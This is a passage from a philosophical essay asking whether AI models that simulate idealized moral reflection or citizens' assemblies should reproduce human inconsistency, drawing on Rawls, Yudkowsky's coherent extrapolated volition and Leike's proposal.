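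John Rawls counted moral judgments as evidence only if they were stable. His *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951) looks for moral principles that fit the "considered" judgments of "competent judges", who are people of ordinary intelligence with open minds, knowledge of the facts and sympathy for the interests at stake. For a judgment to be considered, the judge must have looked into the facts, have nothing to gain and feel certain. Competent judges must also have reached the same judgment in similar cases at other times, so Rawls leaves out judgments that change from one day to the next.

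The trolley case would also fail some of Rawls's other conditions, because he excludes hypothetical cases and prefers ones that come up in ordinary life and aren't especially difficult. He could therefore accept that people waver over trolleys and still keep his method, provided that enough of their everyday judgments are stable. But a model that copied the wavering wouldn't help him, because he tests principles only against judgments that meet his conditions.

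Reflective equilibrium, the method Rawls developed later, gives people more room to revise their judgments. Those judgments become stable only at the end, when people have no reason to revise anything further. The definition doesn't guarantee that everyone will reach the same judgments.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) applied idealization to AI, proposing that an extremely powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so his "volition" is box B.

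Yudkowsky allowed that this process might not yield a single answer, and he called unpredictability in the result "spread". For example, you might predictably want a banana tomorrow, predictably not want one, or predictably have a 30% chance of wanting one. The last case counts as spread whether the uncertainty comes from real randomness, missing facts or a calculation that is too hard to carry out.

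Yudkowsky treated spread as a reason for the AI to do less. Where humanity's course is unpredictable, he wanted the AI to leave options open. He also thought that spread should weaken "do this" instructions much faster than "don't do that" instructions. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would hugely value cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. He says this may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably does justify stopping anyone from destroying existing cheesecake. If the result is too chaotic, he says the AI should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess.

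Before the essay came out, he turned the rules linking the AI's influence to people's agreement into optional additions, because he worried that fixed rules would make a flawed first design too hard to replace. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later description of the proposal, still limits the AI to what most people, once extrapolated, would predictably want.

### A simulated assembly

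Nobody can build Yudkowsky's version, but Jan Leike, then working on alignment at OpenAI, sketched a more modest one in *A Proposal for Importing Society's Values* (2023). AI systems already have to deal with moral questions, such as whether to refuse a request for a racist joke or what to say about abortion, and Leike expected harder ones to follow, such as which scientific research to pursue and which drugs are safe to approve. Citizens' assemblies could deliberate about such questions, but they are slow and expensive. Leike suggested recording groups of people as they deliberate, training a language model on the records, and using the model to simulate deliberations on new questions.

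In his subtitle, he calls this a step towards coherent extrapolated volition. It is only a step, because people in an assembly have better information and more time than survey respondents but still get tired and make mistakes.

The proposal also shows that "human-level variability" is ambiguous, because it could mean how often one person changes their answer or how often two assemblies reach different conclusions. Suppose 60% of the public would favour a policy after deliberating, and none of them ever waver. A random group of 11 would have a majority for the policy only 75% of the time, so two such groups would disagree 37% of the time. Two groups of 101 would disagree only about 4% of the time. (Real members also influence each other, which could raise or lower these figures.)

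Organisers keep real assemblies small because people's time is expensive, but adding members to a simulation costs little. A simulation that matched the disagreement between two groups of 11 would reproduce disagreement caused by a tight budget rather than by anyone's values.

### Why the human level might be enough

One argument for the human standard is that reflection has to start from real people. If a doctor is torn between equity and efficiency but the model standing in for her answers consistently, that consistency might reflect better reasoning or a quirk of training, like Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to answer no whichever way the question was put. Someone who can't tell which it is might prefer a model whose answers vary when the doctor's do.

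This is a good reason to distrust unexplained consistency, but it doesn't make random variation desirable. If a model can't work out which view the doctor would settle on, it can report that uncertainty every time, which is more informative than picking equity on some days and efficiency on others.

Another argument is that no human judge is consistent enough to justify a higher standard. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong mention a similar dispute about virtue. Some theorists treat virtues as ideals that few people reach, and critics find it implausible to base a moral theory on requirements that almost nobody can meet. Experts may not be consistent enough either, since the order of cases also affects philosophers' judgments.

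But some people are steadier than others. On each contested kidney pair, at least a quarter of participants gave the same answer every time, and Kawall cites the philosopher Linda Zagzebski's description of moral exemplars as stable and reliable. When a person answers the same question in five sessions, their majority answer is also steadier than any single answer. And a requirement that is unreasonable for a person may be reasonable for a machine. For example, a hospital shouldn't blame a nurse for misjudging a dose by eye, but it should still buy accurate scales.

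A third argument is that the acceptable amount of variability depends on the stakes. Leike wanted a procedure that people could build in the medium term and that would greatly improve on the current situation, even if it wasn't perfect. If a company's staff now decide how a chatbot handles offensive jokes, a simulated assembly whose judgments vary as much as a real one's might still be an improvement. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong similarly argue that an airplane has to be more reliable than a skateboard because its failures do more harm. By that reasoning, human-level variability could be acceptable for decisions about jokes but not for approving drugs.

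The most serious argument is that some questions may have no single idealized answer. Joe Carlsmith argues in *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021) that there are many ways to idealize a person, that they can lead to different values, and that there may be no fact about which is right. Yudkowsky likewise thought that different possible futures of Fred would probably design different AIs. A model that always gave the same verdict on such a question would wrongly suggest that there is a single idealized answer.

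However, a model can express uncertainty without being inconsistent. A weather forecaster who thinks there is a 30% chance of rain tells every caller "30%", rather than telling three callers "rain" and seven "dry". Similarly, a model can consistently answer that "about 70% of the ways I could extrapolate your views favour patient A". The fact that idealized reflection could lead to several answers is therefore a reason not to always give a one-sided verdict, but it doesn't justify giving different verdicts on different days.

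### A random seed is not a reason

The main argument against the human standard is that idealized reflection should remove the kind of variation that retests measure, such as when the doctor switches to favoring efficiency while tired.

Yudkowsky would ignore even a firm decision if the person would disown its cause. In one of his examples, Fred plans to kill Steve and says he is protecting other people, but in fact he hates Steve. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified by his plan if he hated Steve less. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition doesn't include killing Steve. A verdict that depended on the time of day seems even easier to disown, since few people would want a patient's life to depend on when someone asked them.

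Models have an even less relevant source of variation, the random seed, a number that determines the software's random draws. Kawall considers the worry that an ideal observer's view of a white lie might depend on the weather on a planet of Alpha Centauri. He replies that this is possible, but that we have no reason to take it seriously unless someone explains why the weather would matter. A seed is just as irrelevant to a white lie, but it can change a model's verdict.

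The strength of this argument may depend on why we idealize. In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch argues that the natural reason to trust a judge under ideal conditions is that those conditions help the judge detect something that is true regardless of what anyone thinks, as daylight helps a person judge colours. If there are moral truths of this kind, noise is error. But Enoch argues that philosophers who think our own responses create value can't give this reason. They need another reason to correct a person's responses, and that reason might not rule out every kind of wavering.

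They could appeal to what the person wants. Yudkowsky's formula includes "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", so Fred has a say in which of his traits count. Someone might value their own changeability when choosing a holiday, or even think that moral doubt should make them act differently from one day to the next. A model standing in for that person should respect this. But it would be following their wishes about how to treat doubt, which gives it no reason to copy the average reversal rate of British survey participants.

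### Do small inconsistencies add up?

A person who reflects for a long time makes many judgments, and each one can affect what they consider next. Suppose reflection takes ten steps, and two runs by the same reasoner have a 14% chance of differing at each step. The chance that all ten steps match is .86¹⁰, or about 22%. It would be 90% at the 1% disagreement rate that people show on easy kidney pairs, and 11% at the 20% rate they show on contested pairs.

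This makes a rate of 14% look much worse than it does on a single question. But the calculation relies on three assumptions that may not hold: that the steps are independent, that every step is equally unstable, and that the exact path matters.

If some people are more consistent than others across all their judgments, more of the ten-step paths will match. On six dilemmas, 46% of people never reversed, and extending that share to ten steps gives at least 27% matching paths. In the extreme case where all the reversals come from people who answer by coin toss, 72% of paths would match.

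Differences in the rate between steps have the opposite effect. Suppose eight steps differ 5% of the time and two differ 50% of the time, so the average is still 14%. The chance that all ten match is .95⁸ × .5², or about 17%. A few difficult choices can therefore make a full match less likely than the average rate suggests.

It also matters whether runs that separate come back together. Two people can take different routes and reach the same conclusion, as Nora might if she noticed in step nine that she had made a mistake in step two. Suppose there are only two positions, and that both runs start in the same one. Let *s* be the chance at each step that two runs in the same position separate, and *r* the chance that two runs in different positions rejoin. After *n* steps, the chance that they are in different positions is

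*D* = *s* / (*s* + *r*) × (1 − (1 − *s* − *r*)ⁿ)

| Chance of rejoining at each step | In different positions after ten steps |
|---|---|
| 0% | 78% |
| 14% | 48% |
| 33% | 30% |
| 86% | 14% |

The first row is the original calculation, in which runs that diverge never rejoin. In the last row, runs rejoin so easily that ten steps cause no more disagreement than one. If the steps are separate considerations that a person weighs at the end, longer reflection can even reduce disagreement. For example, if nine considerations all usually favour the same side and each differs between runs 14% of the time, the majority will almost never change.

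Nobody has measured how often people's moral reasoning comes back together in this way after diverging. In the short experiments, reconsidering matching cases made people's judgments more coherent, which suggests some self-correction. But asking people to think harder didn't reduce the effect of the order in which they saw the cases.

Yudkowsky expected that extrapolating a person's wishes could either amplify uncertainty or resolve it. He wrote that uncertainty about what kind of person you want to be could affect hundreds or millions of your other decisions. But he also imagined someone torn between living in Detroit and Salt Lake City who would predictably move to Australia if they were nicer. One commenter in the online discussion *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* was more pessimistic, and argued that the further we extrapolate people's wishes, the harder it becomes to make them cohere.

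The 22% figure therefore shows only that a low reversal rate on single questions doesn't guarantee a stable conclusion. It isn't a prediction about idealized reflection, but it does mean that anyone who builds a simulated assembly should repeat the whole deliberation and compare the final verdicts.

### What more runs can fix

If the verdicts differ, running the simulation many times and taking the majority removes noise, but not errors in the model's usual answer. Suppose the usual answer is right on 90% of questions, and the model gives it 86% of the time. A single run will be right 79% of the time, a majority of three runs 86%, and a majority of 25 runs 90%, which is the maximum.

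Varying the simulated participants may not help much either. One model writes every speech, so it can give the conservative farmer and the socialist student the same blind spot. Pew's digital twins tended to err in the same direction despite their different profiles. Kawall quotes Marilyn Friedman's view that people need dialogue with others because they can't reliably detect their own biases. A simulated dialogue provides this check only to the extent that the simulated people notice different things.

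Taking the majority can also hide how evenly divided a model is. If a model chooses patient A in 55% of runs, the majority of 1,001 runs will be A 99.9% of the time. A retest of the majority verdict would therefore show almost perfect stability, and someone who saw only that verdict would think the question was easy.

### A more demanding standard

A better standard would require that a stand-in almost never vary on clear cases. It may be undecided on close calls, but its answers should make that clear. Irrelevant changes in wording shouldn't affect its verdict, and when the verdict does change, it should change for a reason and stay changed. Rawls and Yudkowsky didn't propose this standard, but parts of it follow from what they wrote.

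The requirement for clear cases could easily become circular, because every model meets it if "clear" just means that the model doesn't vary. Researchers would have to choose the cases beforehand, for example by using Rawls's conditions to find everyday questions on which informed and disinterested people agree. They could then check that the model almost never changes its verdict. If 300 independent pairs of answers contain no disagreements, the true disagreement rate is probably below 1%. For 95% of ten-step paths to match, the rate at each step would have to be about 0.5%, which would take twice as many pairs to confirm.

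Agreement among people doesn't prove that a case is clear, though. Yudkowsky notes that slavery once seemed normal, and asks which modern practices will horrify later generations. A stand-in for idealized reflection might have to reject something that nearly everyone now accepts. The standard allows this, because it requires the model to be stable on such cases, not to agree with the majority. But a stable, unpopular verdict could also be wrong, so the model would have to give reasons that people could examine.

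Fixing the random seed would remove all variation in close calls, but the verdicts would be just as arbitrary, since the other patient might have gotten the kidney with a different seed. The model should report that the case is close and explain why.

Counting a model's answers over many runs isn't a good substitute for this, because the split depends partly on the sampling temperature. The split also doesn't show whether the model lacks information, whether the two claims are equally strong, or whether different ways of reflecting would lead to different answers. These cases call for different responses. A hospital can look for missing information, but further inquiry won't break a tie between equally strong claims.

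Someone might object that hospitals need decisions, not reports of uncertainty, and Yudkowsky's advice to leave options open is of little use when a kidney will spoil within a day or so. If two patients have equal claims, the hospital can hold a lottery. Relying on a model that picks patient A in 86% of runs is different. If the claims are equal, patient B deserves better odds than 14%, and if A's claim is stronger, it isn't clear why B should have any chance. Some philosophers defend lotteries that give better odds to people with stronger claims, but then the hospital should base the odds on the claims and tell the patients about it, rather than leave the odds to the model's temperature setting.

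Some differences in wording aren't clearly irrelevant, such as the narrator's denial in the Earl Grey story. Researchers could ask people who haven't seen the model's answers whether each change matters, and test only the changes that almost all of them consider irrelevant. They would also have to repeat identical prompts to account for ordinary noise in the model's answers.

A defender of the human standard might add that people who reflect from different starting points may never agree, like the two students who learned different versions of the trolley problem. If so, the order of cases could legitimately affect the result. But a stand-in's answer shouldn't depend on which case its user happens to mention first. It could work through the cases in both orders and, if the conclusions differ, report the difference as spread.

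The last requirement, that changes follow reasons and persist, keeps the standard from rewarding stubbornness. Rawls requires a competent judge to be willing to reconsider in light of new evidence and arguments. Keswani and colleagues also raise the possibility of averaging a person's earlier and later preferences. But if the later preference rests on a good argument the person hadn't considered, averaging would undo half of a justified change.

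A changed judgment can persist because of a bad argument or a habit, and one made for a good reason may not last, since the person may find a better argument the next day. It's also unclear what persistence means for a model that starts each conversation afresh. One way to test whether such a model responds to good reasons would be to give it the same argument in many separate conversations. A good argument should move the verdict in the same direction each time, wherever it appears in the prompt, and an irrelevant paragraph of the same length shouldn't move it. The test would also have to include bad arguments, because a model swayed by every argument would otherwise look very responsive to reasons.

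A model could meet all these conditions and still not represent anyone's idealized reflection. Yudkowsky warns that calling a process an extrapolation of someone's volition doesn't make it one, and imagines replacing the person with a potted plant and decoding the movement of its leaves. A sufficiently elaborate decoder could produce stable answers and reasons for them. To find out whether a stand-in is any better than the plant, researchers have to compare it with people who have actually reflected, even though those people waver and their reflection isn't ideal.

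Accurate predictions might not be enough to replace a public decision either. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) argues that language models can't serve some democratic functions, even in principle. If part of the value of an assembly is that citizens make the decision themselves, a simulation lacks that value however well it predicts their decision. Yudkowsky has a similar concern about individuals. He writes that if Fred hears the argument for a different choice and still disagrees, that should settle the matter between Fred and a friend trying to help him.
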